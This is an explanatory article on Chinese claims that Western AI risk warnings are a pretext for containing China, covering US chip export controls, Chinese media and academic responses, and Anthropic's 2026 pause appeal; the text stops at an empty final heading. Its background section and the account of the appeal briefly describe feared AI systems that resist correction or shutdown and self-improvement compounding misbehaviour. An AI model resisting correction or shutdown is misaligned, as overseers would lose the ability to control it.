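# Chinese suspicion that Western AI safety arguments are a pretext for containing China

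## Background: AI risk warnings, chip controls and the word "containment"

Since October 2022 the United States has barred its companies from selling China the most advanced computer chips without a government licence. Over the same period, Western researchers and company heads have warned more and more insistently that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Many Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars connect the two, claiming that Western talk of AI danger serves to justify holding China back (the pretext charge). As proof, they point out that Chinese firms lose access to the chips while the American companies that warn of catastrophe keep building AI.

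Chinese suspicion of AI safety arguments matters because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, so a limit that either country rejects would have little effect. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review that criticizes American policy, argues that no globally acceptable safeguards can exist without China's government and companies. If the Chinese government believes the warnings are a pretext, it has little reason to help write those safeguards.

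### What the warnings are about

The warnings concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. People who worry about loss of control imagine a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and can resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off. Misuse, such as a person or a state getting a model's help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, does not require such a system. By September 2026 the worry about control was so common among American executives that The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) opened with the industry's "unusually grim" mood.

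A "professed fear" is any public statement that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whether or not the speaker believes it. The term is neutral about sincerity because the dispute is over whether the speakers are sincere.

### Why chips, and what an export control does

To train a frontier model, a company runs an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips at once, often for months. People in the field call this computing power compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier systems as increasingly dependent on it. Chips are also a practical target for anyone who wants to slow AI down, whether everywhere or in one country. They are easier to control than ideas or data because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia and a handful of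 other American firms design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the machines used to make them come largely from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, keeps a list of controlled items. A company must apply for a licence to ship one to a restricted destination, and under a "presumption of denial" officials refuse the application by default. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. Some of the rules apply even to foreign factories that use American technology.

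### Two strands, 2022 to 2026

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States was abandoning its "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*). Sullivan also said the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could hurt an adversary as well as deny it dangerous goods. He described AI as a source of economic growth and military power, and did not mention the possibility that it might escape human control.

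The rules followed three weeks later, on 7 October. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters now needed a licence to send China high-performance chips or computers containing them. They also needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which officials would refuse by default if the factory was Chinese-owned. American citizens needed permission to keep helping such factories. The bureau justified the rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses.

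American officials were the first to connect these rules with Sullivan's speech. At a briefing on 13 October, the bureau cited his phrase about the largest possible lead, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a note to clients by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Cabinet members were more guarded. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo denying that Washington wanted a "decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denying any intention to stifle Chinese modernisation. Kot contrasts them with an analyst who thought the economic damage was far out of proportion to the military worry and saw an open attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economic peer. People were therefore already accusing Washington of hiding an economic motive behind a security one before AI catastrophe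 became part of the argument.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. Only American companies were near that level at the time, so they would have borne nearly all of the burden.

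In the autumn of 2023, AI risk warnings and new chip controls came within days of each other. On 17 October the US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip rules. The 2022 version had restricted a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, with slower connections, for the Chinese market. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later used it for its V3 and R1 models, as Jin and colleagues note. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) replaces the connection test with a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that nobody could get round the limit by buying many small chips. It also extends the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China.

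*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the full text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, applies the strictest control to data-centre chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more (roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved), or of 1,600 or more if the chip packs that performance densely enough. Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip scores just under 5,000. Officials now named frontier AI explicitly, and feared that large models would improve the design of weapons, the planning of military operations and the guidance of missiles. They also invited proposals for chips that would work normally in small groups but could not be linked into the huge clusters that frontier training needs. By then the target was clearly China's ability to train large models, and the stated reason was still what the Chinese military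 might do with them.

Two weeks after that announcement, on 1 and 2 November, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attended and joined the United States and about two dozen other countries in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The tightened chip rules took effect on 17 November. A Chinese official following both issues would have seen Western governments invite China to discuss a shared danger and further cut its supply of chips within a month.

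On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 organisations to the Entity List and put controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the measures were meant to impair China's development of its own chip industry and to slow its development of advanced AI that could change warfare. Washington has continued to adjust the controls since.

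The warnings, meanwhile, grew louder and moved from researchers to the companies. In September 2026 several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development at the frontier. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep chips from China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States was after "technological hegemony".

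### Where the strands meet

For a long time, American officials kept clear of the AI safety debate in their public reasons for the controls. None of the three announcements, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, mentions AI escaping its makers. The 2024 announcement comes closest, because in it the bureau worried that advanced models could lower the barrier to cyberweapons and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI companies describe the risk of misuse in almost the same terms, but the bureau gave it as a reason to slow China.

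People and ideas had already moved from AI safety research into chip policy. The Cairo Review traces the controls in part to "compute governance", a proposal to steer AI development by restricting hardware. The proposal first became popular among researchers worried about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). By the Cairo Review's account, a general interest in preventing misuse narrowed around 2021 and 2022 into an interest in stopping China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, identifies Jason Matheny as one of the people behind the controls. He had earlier researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford.

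Both accounts come from critics of the race with China, and influence of this kind is hard to measure. Even if they are accurate, Matheny's career can be read in two ways. A sceptic in Beijing can take it as evidence that the safety movement helped to build the blockade. But it also suggests that at least one person behind the chip controls had been thinking about human extinction well before anyone needed a pretext for them.

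Transformer describes a further motive that is easy to confuse with fear of AI. Officials in the Biden administration came to believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would gain a dominance that no rival could undo. Someone who believes this may fear a Chinese victory rather than AI itself, and so have a strong reason to hold China back but no obvious reason to slow AI development at home.

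### "Containment" in Chinese political language

Containment means deliberately limiting a rival's power. The American diplomat George Kennan popularized the word as a political term in 1947, when he urged a long, patient containment of the Soviet Union, and it became the usual name for American strategy in the Cold War. Chinese texts use one word, 遏制 (*ezhi*), for both that strategy and what they say the United States is doing to China today.

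China was a target of the original Cold War containment policy. After the Communist victory of 1949, the United States withheld recognition for three decades, built alliances around China's coast and banned trade with it for about twenty years. Western governments also ran a joint committee, CoCom, to keep strategic goods from communist countries, and for part of the 1950s its restrictions on China were tighter than those on the Soviet Union. To a reader who knows this history, a ban on advanced chips looks like the same kind of trade control applied to a new product.

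Calling current American policy "containment" is an accusation, and China's top leader long avoided making it so directly. But in March 2023, Xi Jinping told delegates at an annual political congress that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China". RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quoted the remark from the state news agency Xinhua. Hass (2023), in *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"*, calls it uncharacteristically pointed for a Chinese leader and connects it with a wider sense of encirclement in Beijing, fed by America's security partnerships in Asia and the limits on technology. An AFP report in the Bangkok Post, *Xi decries US-led 'suppression' of China*, covered the speech alongside the chip restrictions and Xi's call for private companies to become more self-reliant.

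Xi's complaint was about China's development, and he made it about two weeks before the open letter calling for an AI pause appeared. So when Western calls for an AI slowdown reached a Chinese audience, the explanation that the West was trying to contain China was already available.

Americans also use the word "containment". Within weeks of the October 2022 rules, the American law firm Covington told clients about the administration's new approach to "technology containment" in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). There is therefore little doubt that the controls are meant to limit Chinese power. The pretext charge adds the claim that warnings about AI risk exist, or at least get a hearing, because they make containment look responsible.

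### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the reasoning behind the charge goes like this:

1. Westerners profess fear of a catastrophe from AI.
2. Their measures restrain China more than themselves.
3. Someone truly afraid would restrain himself.
4. So the fear is a pretext.

Distinguishing restraint of others from self-restraint helps in testing this suspicion. Restraint of others mainly burdens another country, as a ban on selling it chips does, while self-restraint mainly burdens whoever adopts it, as a cap on one's own AI training does.

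Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is a factual claim, but the word "their" treats two groups as one. The officials who wrote the chip rules and the researchers who signed the pause letter were mostly different people, and the signers asked for a measure that would have bound American firms. The argument depends mostly on the third step, a general claim about how frightened people behave, which no list of export rules can settle. The conclusion also goes a little further than the steps support. Someone who won't make sacrifices to avoid a danger may not fear it very much, but that alone doesn't show that they talk about it in order to hurt a competitor.

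The argument that AI safety is a pretext for containing China is strongest when the same speaker both warns about AI risks and calls for chip controls. In March 2025, according to The Cairo Review, Anthropic urged the White House to build up testing of AI systems for national security dangers and, in the same submission, to keep strict controls on chips for China.

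## What Chinese commentators claim: four versions of the charge

Chinese critics who call Western AI warnings a pretext may mean any of four things, and some switch between them within a single article. They may doubt that the speakers believe what they say, complain of double standards, point to a company's share price as a motive, or leave motives aside and object to what the proposed rules would do. Evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another, so it helps to write down what we would expect to see if each were true.

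| Claim | What one would expect if it were true | Can the danger still be real? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The fear is invented | Warnings multiply when China gets ahead, and the people who give them don't act as if they believed them | Only by luck, since a person can say something true without believing it |
| (b) The fear is real but applied selectively | Washington punishes Chinese organisations for things it accepts from American ones | Yes |
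| (c) The fear serves company interests | Companies warn when it helps them to sell shares or products, and ask for rules that hurt their rivals most | Yes |
| (d) The rules would freeze the present ranking of countries | The terms of a proposal keep the leaders ahead, even if everyone who backs it is sincere | Yes |

Who is speaking also matters. A ministry's statement is government policy. Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, and Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, print what the authorities find acceptable but do not set policy. University researchers have somewhat more freedom. Most of the texts below are in English, so they were written with foreign readers in mind.

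### The fear is invented

State newspapers make this claim most often, usually about a particular fear. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and a wave of American warnings about Chinese AI followed. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), written by a senior editor at People's Daily and published in Global Times, mocks an article in The Economist about why China must not dominate AI-based warfare. The editor attributes the alarm to Cold War thinking, ideology and a fear of losing technological leadership, and expects today's embargoes to end up in a museum next to the archives of CoCom.

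Three weeks later, Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) generalised this claim, arguing that Washington labels China a threat as soon as it shows signs of overtaking the United States in any field. American intelligence agencies had just reported that China wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, and a day later Washington added 80 organisations to its export control list, over 50 of them based in China.

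The rule fits the months after DeepSeek's success quite well but fits the chip controls badly. The first controls came in October 2022, before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone thought Chinese laboratories were about to take the lead.

Both texts also suggest that the American fear is real. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, told Global Times that the United States was "in a state of panic over China's AI development". The People's Daily editor thought that Washington's real fear was China's potential. On this account, the Americans are honestly afraid of being overtaken, and dishonest only in describing the threat as Chinese aggression. Neither writer discusses the possibility of an AI system escaping its makers' control, one of the dangers named in the 2023 pause letter.

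Li Yan gives a fuller account of why anyone would invent a threat. Li heads the technology and cyber security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Li told People's Daily Online (2026) in June that Washington sees leadership in AI as central to its global power, but would find little support at home or abroad for blocking trade and research without a justification. In Li's account, some Americans therefore present China's AI industry as a danger to national security, which stirs up public feeling, provides a justification for containment and brings allies along. This is the clearest form of the pretext charge, though here too the supposed danger is Chinese AI rather than AI in general.

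The same article contains one piece of evidence that somebody did manufacture alarm. In May 2026 the American journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that the organisation Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to run a campaign in which influencers praised American AI and described Chinese AI as a threat to security, privacy, jobs and children. Lu Chuanying, who studies internet governance at Tongji University in Shanghai, called such campaigns a tool for "decoupling" the two economies and protecting the market share of American firms. If the report is right, some of the talk about a Chinese AI threat was paid advertising. But because the campaign promoted American AI, it is weak evidence that people who warn about the dangers of AI in general are only pretending to believe in them.

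By September 2026 the accusation had spread to warnings about AI in general. When Amodei called for a slowdown, a Global Times editorial said the true agenda was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

### The fear is real but applied selectively

This version of the charge is about double standards, and it comes from the Chinese government itself. American officials had threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of stigmatising Chinese companies on "all manner of groundless pretexts" and of practising "artificial intelligence hegemonism". It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, but did not name any. The alleged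 pretext here was intellectual property theft, so the statement is evidence of how the ministry views American motives in general but has little bearing on warnings of catastrophe.

Chinese media had already found another double standard in the same dispute. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that when Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories in early 2026 of distilling its models, many outlets, including the news site Guancha in a column, replied that the company had trained those models on internet data it had scraped without permission.

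Military AI is the other standard example. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu 2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, compares American warnings about China with reports of what American agencies were doing. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, had reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber missions. The armed forces had reportedly used a model from Elon Musk's company xAI in operations that struck about 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The article also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that China surpassing the United States in AI was the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. The remark is the article's strongest evidence, because a senior American official made this ranking in public.

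Liang and Hu also cite the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models on grounds of national security. They see it as part of an "America First" policy of widening the technological gap. This example is harder to use as evidence of containing China, because the order applied equally to British and Japanese users, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A government might issue such an order to keep a valuable tool for itself, or because it thought the tool dangerous in foreign hands.

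A double standard is stronger evidence of a pretext when the professed fear is loss of control than when it is misuse. If the worry is misuse, it makes sense to care who the user is. The United States fears a nuclear weapon in North Korea more than one in France, but that doesn't mean it is only pretending to find nuclear weapons dangerous. A Chinese reader may resent seeing China ranked with North Korea, but the fear can still be sincere. Loss of control is different because a system that nobody can correct or switch off is dangerous whoever trained it. An American laboratory can produce one as easily as a Chinese laboratory, or sooner if it is ahead. Anyone who claims to fear loss of control but worries only about Chinese laboratories therefore needs to explain why.

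### The fear serves company interests

Chinese analysts look first to a company's finances to explain an American executive's motives. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes telling a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI that Amodei believes democracies should lead in a technology this powerful, and that China therefore should not have the chips. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang thinks that political analysts in Beijing follow the same blogs and debates as their American counterparts but often don't realize how much of it the writers actually believe.

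A policy paper that Anthropic published on 14 May 2026 gave such analysts a lot of material. In "2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership", the company preferred a future in which the United States kept a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. To secure that lead, it wanted tighter chip controls, less Chinese access to American models, penalties for distillation and a push to sell American AI abroad. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) argued that every one of these measures would help Anthropic's business, by belittling its competitors, weakening them or opening markets. The article connected this with Anthropic's prices and advised the company to charge less, since producing 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) reportedly cost two to three times as much with its models as with OpenAI's, and dozens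 of times as much as with DeepSeek's.

The argument is reasonable up to a point, because a seller of expensive models does gain when the government hampers the sellers of cheap ones. It is harder to apply to the appeal that Anthropic published three weeks later, because a pause would stop Anthropic too.

#### Anthropic's June 2026 appeal

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house research body, which published it on 4 June 2026. They reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They said that if such trends continued, AI might one day design and train its own successor without people, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Present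 models occasionally misbehave, and this misbehaviour could then compound from one generation to the next until humans lost control.

Favaro and Clark concluded that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily halt frontier development. They added that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less, since it would only change who was in front.

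#### The Fudan analysis

Thirteen days later, Yao Xu and four colleagues at a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published the most careful Chinese statement of the commercial argument, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They ask why Anthropic raised the danger at this moment, but do not call the danger imaginary.

The Fudan authors begin with the timing of the appeal. In late May Anthropic completed a $65 billion funding round at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and the appeal followed three days later. The Fudan authors argue that safety distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors and is part of what investors pay for. They also observe that the statistics about how much code Claude writes, which alarm people worried about losing control of AI, make the company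 more attractive to potential shareholders. They point out that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause, when his company was much smaller.

The dates are correct, but they prove less than they seem to. Yao and colleagues describe frequent warnings from Anthropic since its first big report on the misuse of Claude in August 2025, so a warning in the week it filed for a listing would be expected anyway. The point about the double use of the statistics is stronger, because it explains how the same publication could be sincere and still be good for the share price.

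The Fudan authors are partly right about the commitment. They write that Anthropic offered "only a vague willingness to participate", and the company said only that it "expects" it would pause under certain conditions, which is well short of a promise. They don't mention that in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier rule under which it would pause training when its models reached defined danger thresholds. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* records that other Chinese commentators had seized on that change.

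But the Fudan paper also makes the appeal sound more drastic than it was. Yao and colleagues write that Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause, and warned that self-improving AI could arrive within two years. Favaro and Clark asked for the option of a pause and offered research and meetings on how to verify one. Their timeline gives the year in which AI starts building itself as "20XX?". The estimate nearest to the Fudan figure is one Clark had posted on social media in May, which put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028. The difference matters for the charge of hypocrisy, because carrying on would look absurd for a company that had demanded an immediate halt but is consistent with wanting the means to halt later, although a company gives up very little by asking for that option.

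Anthropic also has ties with the American security services. In 2025 it introduced versions of Claude for national security customers, won a Department of Defense contract and became the first frontier AI company with a model on the government's classified networks. It prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and refused when the department asked it to drop those restrictions. In February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and said the designation would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

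The NSA nevertheless kept using Mythos. On 5 June, the day after the appeal, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the agency use the model and design offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also described the arrangement and presumed China was one of the targets. Yao and colleagues argue that a company that helps an intelligence agency attack others has little authority to ask the world for a pause. They add that the two prohibitions mainly protect Americans.

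Anthropic's work for the NSA is probably the paper's most persuasive point for Chinese readers, who might reasonably expect to be spied on. But it is stronger evidence against Anthropic's neutrality than against its sincerity, since someone can help an ally spy and still be afraid of losing control of AI. The Fudan paper also treats the company's costly refusal in its quarrel with the Pentagon as brand publicity. Since it counts the NSA work against Anthropic too, it is hard to see what the company could have done that the paper would have counted in its favor.

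Finally, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, five days after the appeal, and the Fudan authors see a mismatch between what the company says and what it does. The releases did not break the conditional offer, since nobody else had paused. Google and Meta had both released new products in the week of the appeal. But Anthropic's releases do show that it would not slow down alone in response to its own warning, as Favaro and Clark had more or less said.

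Much of the case against Anthropic in this paper comes from America. The paper cites David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who thought Anthropic was using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source models. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, quotes his summary of the company's message: "you want the government to save us from... you". The paper also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI on "fear-based marketing", the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the report a "bait and switch", and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The connection with the listing also appeared in the American press first. Fortune (2026) made it on 5 June, in an article listed in the Fudan references.

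People outside China also make this version of the charge, and it doesn't depend on a plot against China. But the critics Chinese commentators cite have their own interests and disagreements. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and Sacks had been quarrelling with Clark over regulation since 2025. Marcus and LeCun mostly argue that self-improving AI is further off than Anthropic thinks. If they are right, Anthropic is mistaken or exaggerating, which is different from exploiting a real danger for profit.

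Commercial motives may well explain the timing and tone of a company's warnings, but they do not explain why university researchers with no shares to sell gave the same warnings earlier.

### The rules would freeze the present ranking

The last version does not depend on any theory about motives, and it is the closest to official Chinese policy. At a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Xi Jinping announced China's own programme for governing AI. The full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures"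 that disrupt supply chains.

The passage doesn't name a country, but only the United States had recently restricted chip sales to China. Governments rarely draft such documents overnight, so the passage was probably a response to the original controls of 2022, and the new ones made it topical.

The same document calls the risks of AI "unpredictable". It asks for testing based on level of risk, measures against misuse by terrorists, and research that ensures AI "always remains under human control". ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* reads it as using Western safety language to protect China's access to AI. That reading is fair, but one can consistently want strict rules on dangerous systems and insist that the rules should not decide who gets to build them.

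China took much the same position in Geneva on 14 May 2024, at its first official talks on AI with the United States. According to the Foreign Ministry's summary, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, both sides recognised that AI brought risks as well as opportunities. China wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance, and "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in the field. PBS reported that the Americans complained about the misuse of AI by China and others. The talks produced no agreement.

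The next day the state press turned the ministry's objection into an accusation about motives. Global Times' *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024) called it hypocritical to block and sanction a country while talking to it about shared risks. The diplomats had objected to the restrictions and recognised the risks in the same short statement, but had not said that either cast doubt on the other.

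China has made this kind of argument before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Chinese government, which was about a year away from its first test, denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. Fallout from the tests was a real danger, and the treaty reduced it. But the treaty also placed a much heavier burden on a country that had never tested a bomb than on those that had tested hundreds.

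Whether an AI slowdown would preserve the current ranking depends on its design. Suppose American laboratories are a year ahead. If everyone stops on the same day, they stay a year ahead for as long as the pause lasts. If everyone instead agrees not to exceed a certain level of capability, the Americans reach that ceiling first and the Chinese catch up a year later. The pause letter of March 2023 was of the second kind, with GPT-4 as the ceiling.

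Anthropic's appeal of June 2026 could be of either kind. Favaro and Clark wrote of laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", but did not specify the conditions. They also warned against a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors" catch up. They did not name these actors, but a Chinese reader who had seen the company's paper from three weeks earlier would quickly have assumed they meant Chinese ones. Holger Mueller, an American technology analyst quoted in the Fudan paper, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape to protect its own position. Chinese commentators ask the same question about countries instead of companies.

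A country in second place would be expected to ask for equal rights to develop AI. But the principle can still be right even though it serves China's interests, just as warnings about AI can be right even though America wants to keep its lead.

### Distrusting the speakers and fearing the technology

Many of the people who voice these suspicions also say that AI is dangerous. Li Yan, who accused some Americans of supplying excuses for containment, told People's Daily Online that the misuse of large models was a new security risk shared by all countries. In the same article Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, blamed geopolitics for the abuse of the idea of security and listed "potential autonomous risks" among the dangers that no country could handle alone. The Fudan authors seem to treat the appeal for a pause as more than a sales pitch, since they spend a good part of their paper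 on whether a pause could work. They doubt it, mainly because companies can train models in secret and thousands of smaller groups would remain outside any agreement.

The clearest case is Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March, Xiao's *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), published on a website about US-China relations, urged the two countries not to become joint contributors to "systemic, or even existential, risk". In September, Xiao attributed Amodei's proposals on China partly to commercial competition, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

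In May, Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* explained how such suspicion can arise even if nobody is lying. Once two countries describe AI as a race, each assumes that the other's gain is its own loss. Policymakers then interpret "even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive or strategic moves", and well-meant offers of cooperation look like attempts to gain an advantage. Each misreading makes the next one more likely. Xiao sees the same danger in technical accidents, because a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack and leave little time to find out whether it was one.

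Xiao argues that in a race, an honest precaution and a hostile move look alike to the other side, but does not claim that Western precautions are honest. The argument applies equally to Americans who study Chinese proposals. Xiao therefore recommends small steps that require little trust, such as exchanges on how to test AI systems, joint exercises on what to do when one fails, and a channel for reporting incidents. These steps would keep the management of shared risks separate from competition over capabilities.

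Most of the evidence for all four versions comes from ministries, party newspapers and policy institutes, whose views may not be typical. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, one of them by Amodei, and found that 85% reported what the essays said without taking a side.

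## How widely the suspicion is held, and whether it is sincere

Chinese technology media presented the Western warnings much more favourably than Global Times did. Duff took the 61 pieces mostly from technology and finance sites, popular WeChat accounts and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Coverage of two of the four essays probably reached over a million people. They were Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China race to build superhuman AI. A day after Amodei's essay came out, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised it earnestly and described him as "gentle and elegant".

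In that essay Amodei also named the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat, but many Chinese readers never saw that part. Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial site, published an almost complete translation but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm's version replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Only 18% of the pieces about Amodei's essay mentioned competition between the United States and China, compared with 60% of those about *AI 2027*. Duff thinks the writers and editors mostly censored themselves, since anyone in China could open the originals.

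The friendly reception is therefore weaker evidence than the 85% neutral coverage suggests, because the essay hardly mentions China and few people would suspect it of being part of a plot to contain the country. But its arguments about losing control of AI clearly interested a large audience, and the censors let them circulate.

Opinion seems to have hardened in September 2026. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on a personal blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The post went viral, and Zhang found the replies on Chinese social networks overwhelmingly supportive. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of risk as stale alarmism.

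Liu has his own worries about AI. He expects it to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes models run fast, and he fears a future in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He continues his work because he reasons that other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, an argument also common in American laboratories.

Distrust of American AI companies extends beyond the party press and DeepSeek's admirers. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* discusses an article about American technology monopolies from Beijing Cultural Review. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, calls the Review an influential platform for liberal intellectuals. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, Zhou (2026) explains the American warnings as part of a struggle between laboratories, chip companies and lobbyists over who gets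 to define "safety". Zhou is suspicious of American motives but does not present China as the main target.

### Doubting the danger rather than the speakers

A person can also be unconcerned by the warnings without thinking that anyone is lying. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. KPMG and the University of Melbourne questioned about 1,000 people per country around the turn of 2025, well before the disputes of 2026. Chinese state media have welcomed the result, and Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests that it reflects practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

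The survey measured optimism about AI, not distrust of Americans. Someone optimistic about AI may think Amodei is sincere but wrong. No published poll seems to have asked Chinese people why they think Americans warn about AI, so the share who consider the warnings a pretext is unknown.

Faith in the state is another reason for calm about AI in China. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting the people responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Lin (2026) found that people in China saw loss of control as a purely American problem and that developers dismissed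 the alarm as hypocrisy.

This calm probably feeds the suspicion. If you think any government could switch off a misbehaving machine, an American executive who talks about extinction sounds odd, and a hidden motive is an easy explanation.

The opinions people publish in China are also a poor guide to what they think. Wang describes how censors removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, and how Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, lost her social media account after criticising state surveillance. Independent groups that might organise opposition to AI hardly exist any more. People who take Amodei's fears seriously can apparently say so on Zhihu, but anyone who thinks the chip controls are justified would be wise to keep quiet, so agreement with the government on this point looks more complete than it is.

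### Scientists who accept the extreme risks

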